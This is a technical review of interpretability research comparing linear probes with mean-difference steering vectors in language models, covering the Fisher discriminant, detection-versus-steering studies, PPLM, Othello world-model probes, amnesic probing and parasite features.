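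Suppose that hidden states have an average of $\mu_0$ without the attribute and $\mu_1$ with it, and that they scatter around both averages in the same way, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The mean difference is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. The score $w \cdot h$ differs between the classes by $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ on average, and its variance within each class is $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good detector makes the difference large compared with the spread:

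$$d'(w) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant leaves $d'$ unchanged, so it is enough to fix $w \cdot \Delta\mu = 1$ and look for the smallest variance. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the condition $\Sigma w \propto \Delta\mu$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which SASA also uses as its toxicity classifier. If the hidden states in each class follow a normal distribution, no other score has a higher AUROC, and a logistic probe trained on enough texts converges to the same direction. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

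A case with two dimensions shows how far apart the two directions can be. Let $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, so the classes differ only in the first entry, and let both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

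The discriminant lies 42 degrees from the mean difference. It gives the second entry almost as much weight as the first, although the second entry has the same average in both classes. The two entries share most of their noise, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first lowers the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the difference between the average class scores at 1. The AUROC is about 0.95 for the discriminant and 0.76 for the mean difference.

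The second entry makes this direction worse for steering. Adding $(1, -0.9)$ to the average hidden state without the attribute, $(0, 0)$, gives $(1, -0.9)$, while the average with the attribute is $(1, 0)$. The classifier gives the edited state a score of 1.81, compared with an average of 1 for real texts with the attribute. But in those texts, a first entry of 1 usually comes with a second entry near 0, and $-0.9$ is about two standard deviations below that. Part of the edit therefore makes the hidden state unusual. Adding $\Delta\mu$ instead would give exactly $(1, 0)$, the average with the attribute.

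*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem for recordings of brain activity. It distinguishes a backward model, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from a forward model, which describes how the signal produces the measurements. A classifier is a backward model, and its weights can be large for sensors that have nothing to do with the signal. Such weights could dangerously mislead a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue. Steering is similar because it also requires knowing where to intervene.

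Haufe and colleagues also showed how to convert the weights of a linear classifier into the pattern that the signal produces:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot h)}$$

Here $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the data, including the difference between the classes. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes*, for example, used this conversion to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions. In the two-dimensional case with equally common classes, $\Sigma_h w$ is $(0.44, 0)$, which points along the mean difference. The same holds for any discriminant of this kind. If a fraction $\pi$ of the texts has the attribute, then $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, and

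$$\Sigma_h \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \bigl(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\bigr)\,\Delta\mu$$

This argument supports steering with $\Delta\mu$ but doesn't prove that it will work. The pattern describes how hidden states differ between two sets of texts. The later layers may not respond to that difference, and the sets may differ in more than the attribute.

### Comparing detection and steering along a family of directions

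Most comparisons have tested one probe against one mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions in between as well. Their family is

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that makes full use of the covariance, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. Some regularisation is unavoidable, because $\Sigma$ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than entries in a hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-dimensional case $\tau = 1$, and the family looks like this:

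| $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle to $\Delta\mu$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 0.95 |
| $\tau$ | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 |
| $10\tau$ | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |

The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. The truthfulness data were 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each direction was computed from about half of the texts and tested on the rest.

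AUROC measured detection. The steering effect for truthfulness was the increase in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the increase in the log-odds of words such as "great" over words such as "terrible".

A direction could appear to steer better simply because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compared the steering effects of all directions at strengths that produced the same average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token distributions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They fixed this divergence at a value between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, so the interventions were mild.

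Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$ in all six combinations of model and attribute, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest at larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, which is much closer to the mean difference. Gemma's mean differences steered both attributes even though they were barely better than chance at detecting them, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63.

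How well the best probe steered, compared with the mean difference, depended on the attribute. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe had 99 to 111 per cent of the mean difference's effect, and directions between the two steered better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, its effect was 27 to 56 per cent larger than the mean difference's.

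Much of this follows if only the part of a push along $\Delta\mu$ changes the behaviour. A direction's relative effect is then its cosine similarity with $\Delta\mu$ times its relative strength at the fixed side effect. Near the best probe, the cosine similarity was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, too little to make up for the low similarity. Across the family, the calculated and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The calculation underestimated the effects for Gemma and for sentiment in all three models, so the part of a push at right angles to $\Delta\mu$ sometimes helps too.

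### The control with matched texts

The probe and the steering experiment used slightly different texts, which could create a gap by itself. For sentiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt began with an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same texts for both. The table gives steering effects as a multiple of the mean difference's effect:

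| Attribute and model | $\lambda=\tau$, original texts | $\lambda=\tau$, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
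| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detection direction was. For sentiment, however, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, so much of the earlier sentiment result came from the choice of texts.

The matched figures for sentiment at $\lambda = \tau$ probably exaggerate how badly the best probe steers, because that setting no longer gave the best probe. In Llama, the best probe was at $32\tau$, where its direction was much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing the instruction cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19, so the ratio of 1.87 mostly reflects that weaker effect.

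In a further test at ten depths, the gap between the best direction for detection and the best direction for steering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, attribute and layer. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. Detection accuracy was also a poor guide to which layer to steer. In Llama, the best AUROC for truthfulness was nearly the same at layer 10 (0.946) and layer 28 (0.937), but the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011.

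Sadeghi and Becker tested two attributes and three models, and they measured changes in probability, not the quality of generated text. A higher probability for the true answer may not change which answer the model gives. They also computed the truthfulness directions from the same collection of questions they tested on, and such directions often transfer poorly to other collections.

Their directions come from a formula, so the results do not apply exactly to trained probes. A logistic probe's ridge penalty is a similar adjustable setting. If the penalty is very strong and the classes are equally common, the weights point along the mean difference. Hsu and colleagues found that logistic probes and mean differences steered about equally well, and strong penalties are one possible reason. Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy, as Gao and colleagues did, selects the best detector, but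 a stronger penalty might give a better steering direction.

### Moving directions to another model

A probe and a steering direction also need different treatment when a user transfers them from one model to another. Suppose a linear map $M_{A \to B}$ converts model A's hidden states into approximations of model B's. A steering direction $\delta$ is a change in a hidden state, so the map applies to it directly, giving $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$. A probe turns a hidden state into a score. To use A's probe on model B, one has to convert B's hidden state back to A's space first, which gives

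$$w_A \cdot (M_{B \to A}\, h_B) = (M_{B \to A}^{\top} w_A) \cdot h_B$$

The transferred probe is therefore $M_{B \to A}^{\top} w_A$. Using the steering rule to transfer a probe often failed badly. When Sadeghi and Becker used it to transfer truthfulness probes to Gemma, the probes kept only 10 per cent of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe. With the correct rule, they kept 88 or 89 per cent.

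Across all pairs of models, transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the performance above chance, and transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. Probes did better in 11 of 12 cases. AUROC exaggerates this advantage because it changes little near its maximum of 1. On the $d'$ scale, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and did better in nine cases. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text. The maps were less accurate on the texts used to test the attributes, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

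### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The comparison along the family shows which directions steer better but only roughly explains why. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive the effect of a small push from the computation that follows it. They define the expression of a concept as the total probability of the tokens associated with it. This equals $r \cdot p$, where $r$ is a vector with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token, and $p$ is the model's next-token distribution.

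A small push $v$ at some layer changes the logits by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. The softmax turns this into a change in the probabilities of $(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top)Jv$. The change in expression is therefore

$$r^{\top}\bigl(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\bigr)Jv = \operatorname{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\operatorname{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

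The covariance, standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and correlation all weight each token by its probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first expresses the concept. A push raises the first token's logit by 0.1 and lowers the third's by 0.1. The capacity is 0.078, the responsiveness is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.90. Their product is 0.035, and the exact increase in the first token's probability is also 0.035 to three decimal places.

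Capacity measures how much the push changes the relative logits of likely tokens. It is zero if the push raises every logit equally, because that leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Responsiveness depends only on the context. It equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is 0.5 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $q = 0.0001$. Alignment is negative when the push mostly raises the probabilities of tokens that do not express the concept.

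Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write texts with and without each concept. To see how capacity, responsiveness and alignment combine, they steered with mean differences in 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the cases by whether each factor was in its highest or lowest quarter. The effect was 84 per cent smaller when capacity was low, and 95 per cent smaller when responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

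In a typical context, the effective number of directions that influence the output was between 23 and 47 out of several thousand, depending on the model. Mean differences had 26 per cent more capacity to influence the output than linear probes of the same length, and 90 per cent more than random directions. The noise-cancelling part of a probe may therefore often lie in directions that have little effect on later layers.

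Context also limits what steering can do, because steering mostly selects among continuations that were already plausible. While the text remained reasonably fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5 per cent of tokens that were already most likely. This was also true of random directions.

Shafran and Geva found that the direction that best promotes a concept varies with context. They calculated this direction for each context and, in most models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When they used one context's best direction in another, it kept at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the second context's own best direction, and less than 10 per cent in early layers.

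The effect of steering also depends on the token position. In one experiment, researchers gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and steered towards green. The last token had the greatest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The estimated effect of steering at "green", seven positions earlier, was 3.2 times as large as at the last token.

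The formula also helps interpret Sadeghi and Becker's results. For a small push, the KL divergence is about half the square of the capacity. If the push along each direction is scaled to give the same KL divergence $K$ as its side effect, every push has a capacity of about $\sqrt{2K}$, and the change in expression is about $\sqrt{2K}$ times responsiveness times alignment. Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect on neutral sentences, so this holds only roughly for their results, but their comparison probably reflects differences in alignment more than in capacity.

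### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva used these findings to train probes that steer better. For each concept and layer, they averaged the matrix $J^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$ over the training texts, including effects on the next few tokens. They kept the 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which span the directions with the most capacity. They then trained a linear probe as usual, except that after each gradient step they projected its weights back onto that span. They call the result a causal probe.

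They steered continuations of 16 neutral openings, choosing the strength separately for each direction, and combined ratings for the concept and for fluency into one score. The median score was higher with causal probes than with ordinary probes, by 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, so other directions can largely replace the ones most useful to an ordinary probe for detection.

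Causal probes often steered only about as well as mean differences, which need no training or derivatives, so their gain over ordinary probes is a smaller advance in steering than it looks. It is also unclear whether higher capacity explains the gain, since a stronger push can make up for low capacity, and the search for the best strength allowed for that. The restriction may improve alignment, or it may help because very strong pushes along low-capacity directions take the hidden state outside the range that later layers can handle.

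Averaging several probes can also improve steering. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama 3.1 8B one instruction in the system prompt and a contradictory one from the user, such as JSON versus plain text. The discriminant best separated responses that followed the system prompt from those that followed the user, but steering with it raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the average of four logistic probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0 per cent.

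At a slightly lower strength, the average reached 39.5 per cent, while the four probes used separately reached 11 to 26 per cent. Averaging probably cancels the parts of each probe that correct for noise in one kind of conflict and keeps what the probes have in common. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the mean difference, so their study doesn't show whether it would have done as well.

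### Where the mean difference fails

The mean difference does not steer well in every study. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about places and events that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000, and the mean difference also separated them perfectly. But adding the mean difference made the model less likely to refuse to answer and more likely to invent something.

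This seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker, who also steered models towards admitting ignorance. Their mean difference, computed on factual questions from the PopQA dataset, made all three of their models answer "I don't know" more often. The most likely explanation is that the two teams labelled their examples differently. Galeone and colleagues contrasted real with invented subjects, whatever the model answered. Sadeghi and Becker labelled questions by the model's own answers, and the model had declined to answer 68 to 92 per cent of the questions in their "unknown" class. A mean difference can promote only what distinguishes its two sets of texts, and theirs captured the difference between declining and answering correctly, which is close to the behaviour they wanted.

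Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a second detection direction and a refusal direction, which they built from the rows of the output matrix that correspond to particular tokens. The detection direction, for instance, favours openings such as "Unfortunately" over ones such as "The". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and it was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They regard this small positive value as a consistent sign that detection and control are separate.

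The cosine similarity may come largely from the choice of tokens. Both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The", but they have opposite preferences on "It". If the rows for different tokens had equal lengths and were at right angles to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11. The failure of the mean difference is stronger evidence of a gap between detection and steering because it does not depend on the token lists.

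In contrast, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrote plain JSON or put it inside a code block. This direction was the output row for an opening brace minus the output row for a code-block marker. Adding it to layers 20 to 25 removed the code block in every test, which none of 100 random directions did.

Galeone and colleagues argue that the angle between the detection and control directions does not show how steerable a behaviour is. The angle for format appears to be zero because they used the same vector for both roles, and a detection direction computed from hidden states was almost at right angles to that vector. Llama 3.2 1B had about the same angle as Gemma for questions about invented subjects, but it refused to answer all of them without any steering.

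They also tried a direction rotated 15 degrees from the detection direction towards the refusal direction. On new questions, it raised refusals from the unsteered model's 40 per cent to 73 per cent for obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 per cent for subtler inventions. The steered model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. Because these results were compared only with the unsteered model, the rotation may have contributed little to the improvement. In a smaller test on 20 invented subjects, the detection direction alone reached 85 per cent and the rotated one 90 per cent, a difference of one question.

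The mean difference can also fail because of the layer chosen. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied questions with one-token answers, such as which continent a country belongs to. To predict where steering would work, he used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. He scored each layer by how often the top token was already the right answer. Across 24 controlled sets of questions in five models, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect that a mean difference achieved.

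Probe accuracy did not show which layers could be steered. A logistic probe classified the answers with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering London prompts towards Paris also had no effect at the middle layer. At layer 22 of 26, where the answers began to appear in the logit lens, the steered model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

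Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens never detects, which usually cannot be steered at all. Among the remaining concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and 0.84 or higher in three others. In one exception, gender, the logit lens was right half the time, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the starting probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement. But in Shafran and Geva's formula, a probability of 0.4 gives a responsiveness of 0.49, which is close to the maximum. Low capacity or poor alignment is therefore a likelier cause, unless the average of 0.4 comes from prompts with probabilities near 0 and 1.

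Billa's results favour late layers, while Sadeghi and Becker found that truthfulness was easiest to steer near the middle and almost impossible to steer near the top. The results may differ because they measured different things. Billa looked at one token, which an edit just below the output can change directly. Sadeghi and Becker measured truthfulness over whole answers, and an edit at a middle layer can influence more of the computation for each later token through the key-value cache. When they measured sentiment, they also looked only at the next word, and steering still had a strong effect in the late layers of all three models.

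### Detecting with one direction and steering with another

If different directions are best for detecting a concept and steering it, a program can use both. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on PopQA, using a probe to determine whether to steer and the mean difference as the steering direction. Without the probe, steering towards "unknown" made the models decline 18 to 44 per cent more of the questions to which they had given wrong answers that rarely recurred when they answered again. For wrong answers that the models repeated consistently, the increase was only 2 to 5 per cent. The models also declined 1 to 7 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly.

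Steering only the questions that the probe flagged kept 65 per cent of the benefit for unstable errors in Llama, 84 per cent in Qwen and 95 per cent in Gemma. In Llama, the share of correct answers lost fell from about 7 to 2 per cent. Steering every question more weakly would also have reduced the losses, but at the same cost it would have prevented fewer unstable errors:

| Model | Steering only flagged questions (percentage points) | Steering all questions (percentage points) |
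|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 25 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 15 |

The probe was not essential, since Sadeghi and Becker could also flag questions by the entropy of the model's first answer token, a measure of uncertainty that requires no classifier. In Llama, this kept 90 per cent of the benefit while losing 3.4 per cent of the correct answers. In Qwen, it kept less of the benefit and lost more correct answers than the probe did.

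## What successful control shows about how concepts are represented

If pushing a model's hidden states along a direction makes its text more positive, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents sentiment by that direction. This conclusion combines four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What steering with a classifier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability: a classifier can detect the concept from hidden states | Accuracy on new texts, compared with control tasks | Little beyond the classifier's own accuracy |
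| Control: changing activations along the direction changes the text as intended | Better results than random changes with equal side effects | Direct evidence |
| Use: the model's ordinary computation depends on the direction | Worse performance when the direction is missing | Weak evidence, because later layers at least respond to the direction |
| Specificity: the direction carries only this concept | Tests that vary other properties independently | Almost nothing, unless someone also measures other attributes |

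A toy model shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the logit for "great" is $h_1 + h_2$. In ordinary text, $h_1$ and $h_3$ both rise with positive sentiment, while $h_2$ is always zero. A classifier can detect sentiment from $h_1$ or $h_3$, and adding to $h_1$ or $h_2$ makes "great" more likely. But the model normally uses only $h_1$, so removing $h_2$ or $h_3$ would not change the logit. $h_1$ might also rise with formality, in which case it would not be specific to sentiment.

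### Experiments from 2017 to 2023

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict 82 million Amazon reviews one byte at a time. When they fitted linear classifiers to the network's state, they found that one unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier on all the units. They then held the unit at 1 or −1 during generation, which produced positive or negative reviews respectively.

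This is good evidence that sentiment can be decoded from the unit, but the evidence that the unit can control sentiment is informal. Radford and colleagues printed sample reviews without scoring them, and some of the negative ones contained praise. They also concluded from the two accuracies that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because other units could hold the same information. Training a classifier on the remaining 4,095 units would have tested whether they do.

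*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used a classifier's gradient to correct a recurrent language model's grammatical errors. The model was tested on choosing between singular and plural verbs, often with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. Classifiers predicted the verb's number from the model's activations, and they were less accurate on sentences where the model went on to give the wrong verb a higher probability. This difference already appeared at the subject.

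They therefore intervened after the model had processed the subject. The program computed the gradient of the classifier's error, moved the activations a small step towards the correct grammatical number and let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set contained only 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the net gains were 3 and 18 sentences.

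The correction persisted over the following words and spread to parts of the network that the program had not edited. Giulianelli and colleagues took this as evidence that the classifiers had found features the model uses. The link between the classifiers' mistakes and the model's own errors supports this interpretation, since it appeared without intervention. However, they compared the edited model only with the unedited one, and the program had to be given the right answer for every sentence.

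Classifier accuracy does not always fall when a model makes mistakes. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examined a network trained to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Classifiers could recover much of the grammatical information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicted the wrong one. These classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model uses the information a classifier can decode from it.

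Tucker and colleagues applied the gradient method to sentence structure in *What if This Modified That?* (2021). They gave ambiguous sentences to a model trained to fill in blanks. For example, in "The man saw the girl and the dog ... tall", the missing verb is "was" if only the dog is tall, and "were" if the man saw that both were tall. One type of probe estimated how far apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers changed the hidden states until this probe's distances matched one of the readings.

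The model's predictions for the blank then shifted towards the verb that fitted the chosen reading. Probes with hidden layers worked better than a linear probe. Probes that estimated each word's depth in the tree, rather than the distance between words, produced no consistent change, although both measures describe the same tree. Failure with one probe therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

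Othello offered a cleaner test because its rules determine exactly what should happen after an edit. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Non-linear probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for linear probes.

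Li and colleagues then chose a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square, and moved the activations $x$ to reduce the probe's error for that board:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

After this edit, the model's predicted moves were mostly the legal ones for the changed board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, where it could not have memorised the right moves, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

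The linear probes had been weak because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect, and adding their directions changed the board state about as effectively as the earlier gradient edits.

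If a piece's ownership is $m = \pm 1$ and the player to move is $t = \pm 1$, the piece's colour is the product $t\,m$, which no linear function of $t$ and $m$ can reproduce. A concept that looks non-linear in the variables an experimenter chooses may therefore be linear in the variables the model uses.

In the same year, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia models in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Several methods, including mean differences and linear probes, gave very similar directions for sentiment. Changing the component along this direction changed the sentiment of the models' predictions. To test whether a model used the direction, they removed it while the model classified sentences from film reviews. This eliminated 76 per cent of the model's accuracy above chance, a loss that would reduce a score of 90 per cent on a two-way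 choice to about 60 per cent.

Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of the loss. The model apparently summarizes a phrase's sentiment at the comma that follows it, and later tokens use that summary. Of the experiments described so far, this one provides the best evidence that the model uses the direction.

### What PPLM adds

When PPLM promotes the words on a list, related words outside the list also become more likely. The presence of the listed words in the text doesn't fully explain this, because other topical words became rarer when Yang and Klein boosted listed words by a constant amount. Dathathri and colleagues argue that changing the activations shifts the meaning of the text in a way that reweighting the listed words can't.

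The spread to related words shows that GPT-2 treats words on the same topic alike in some respects. It does not require a direction for the topic as a whole. The logit of a token $v$ is the product of its output vector $u_v$ and the final hidden state. If an edit moves that state by $\epsilon\, u_{\text{laws}}$ to promote "laws", the logit of "philosophers" changes by

$$\epsilon\; u_{\text{philosophers}} \cdot u_{\text{laws}}$$

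This is positive whenever the two output vectors point in broadly similar directions. Overlap between individual words could therefore produce the whole effect.

The sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews but also steered texts about potatoes and paintings. In Uber AI's code, the classifier affects the cache only through the next token's probabilities. So in each update, the classifier determines which next words would raise its score, and backpropagation through GPT-2 then finds changes to the keys and values that make those words more likely.

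Only the classifier's part requires a representation of sentiment. To work on texts about potatoes, the classifier must respond to praise of potatoes much as it responds to praise of films. This suggests that GPT-2's top layer encodes sentiment similarly across subjects, which is evidence that sentiment can be decoded in new contexts. The other part would work even if no key or value in the cache normally represented sentiment.

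### Could a gradient work without a dedicated representation?

Almost any differentiable score has a gradient. If $s$ is a score that depends on the cache $H$, and $g$ is its gradient, a small step of length $\epsilon$ gives

$$s\!\left(H + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) \approx s(H) + \epsilon \lVert g \rVert$$

A rise in PPLM's own score is almost no evidence that GPT-2 has a dedicated representation of the attribute. PPLM adjusts the model's cache along the gradient of that score, so the score rises unless the gradient is zero. For a text of 20 tokens, GPT-2 medium's cache contains about 980,000 numbers, while its vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens. With so many numbers to adjust, PPLM could probably also promote a list of unrelated words, such as "teapot" and "gravel", but this would not show that GPT-2 has a concept that covers exactly those words.

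A rise in human ratings is better evidence than a rise in the classifier's score, because the gradient does not optimise the ratings directly. Nor is such a rise guaranteed, since annotators did not find that PPLM's updates made text more like clickbait. But higher ratings for positive sentiment mainly show that the classifier's score agrees with what people call positive, and that the edited activations can make the model produce suitable words. Both can be true without the cache having a dedicated direction for positive sentiment.

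If a concept has its own direction, edits for different texts should have much in common. The Controller of Yang and colleagues could predict useful edits for new openings, which suggests a shared component, but Shafran and Geva found that the most effective direction for a concept differs greatly between contexts. The gradient probably combines a component that works in many texts with changes that work only in the current one. A direction fixed in advance can use only the shared component, so its success on new texts is stronger evidence for a separate direction than the success of a gradient recomputed at every token.

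The Othello experiment also tests this explanation. The probe's error depended only on which pieces were on the board. The program never specified which moves to prefer, and the probe had no information about the rules. An arbitrary change that altered only the probe's output would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves, especially on a board that legal play can't reach. The syntax experiment has the same advantage, because the program edited distances in a tree and the verb changed as a result. In PPLM, by contrast, the objective already rewards the words that count as success.

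### Information the model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues directly tested whether a model uses a property that a classifier can detect in its hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property in the hidden states of BERT, a model that predicts missing words. They then removed the component of the hidden states along the classifier's direction, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until linear classifiers could no longer detect the property. If BERT used the property, its predictions should get worse.

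Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from about 94 to 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to about 90 per cent. Removing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, although classifiers could detect it well. A property's importance to the model did not correlate with the accuracy of the classifier that detected it.

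This is a serious objection to inferring that a model uses an attribute because a classifier can decode it from the hidden states. Steering partly answers the objection, since moving a hidden state along a direction can't change the text unless it affects later computation. But an artificial change along a direction can affect later computation even if the model doesn't depend on that direction in ordinary text, as $h_2$ in the toy model shows.

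Removal experiments can also be hard to interpret. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted most of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random dimensions did nearly as much damage. A model may compensate for a missing direction by relying on other components, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the model normally ignores that direction.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

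Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how an intervention can pass a causal test and still misrepresent the model. They examine swaps between two texts, a source and a base. The program measures a supposed feature in both and changes the base's hidden state so that the feature takes the source's value. If the output changes as predicted, the test counts the feature as real. With a linear map, the swap has the form

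$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \bigl(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\bigr)\, w$$

The vector $r$ determines what the program measures, and $w$ determines what it changes. Nothing guarantees that the model itself connects the two.

For example, suppose the first entry of a hidden state is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, while the second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. "The man" has the state $(-1, -1)$ and "the woman" has $(1, -1)$, since both take singular verbs. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, swapping in the value from "the woman" changes the state for "the man" to

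$$(-1, -1) + 2\,(1, 1) = (1, 1)$$

After the intervention, the model predicts "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender for that purpose. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output.

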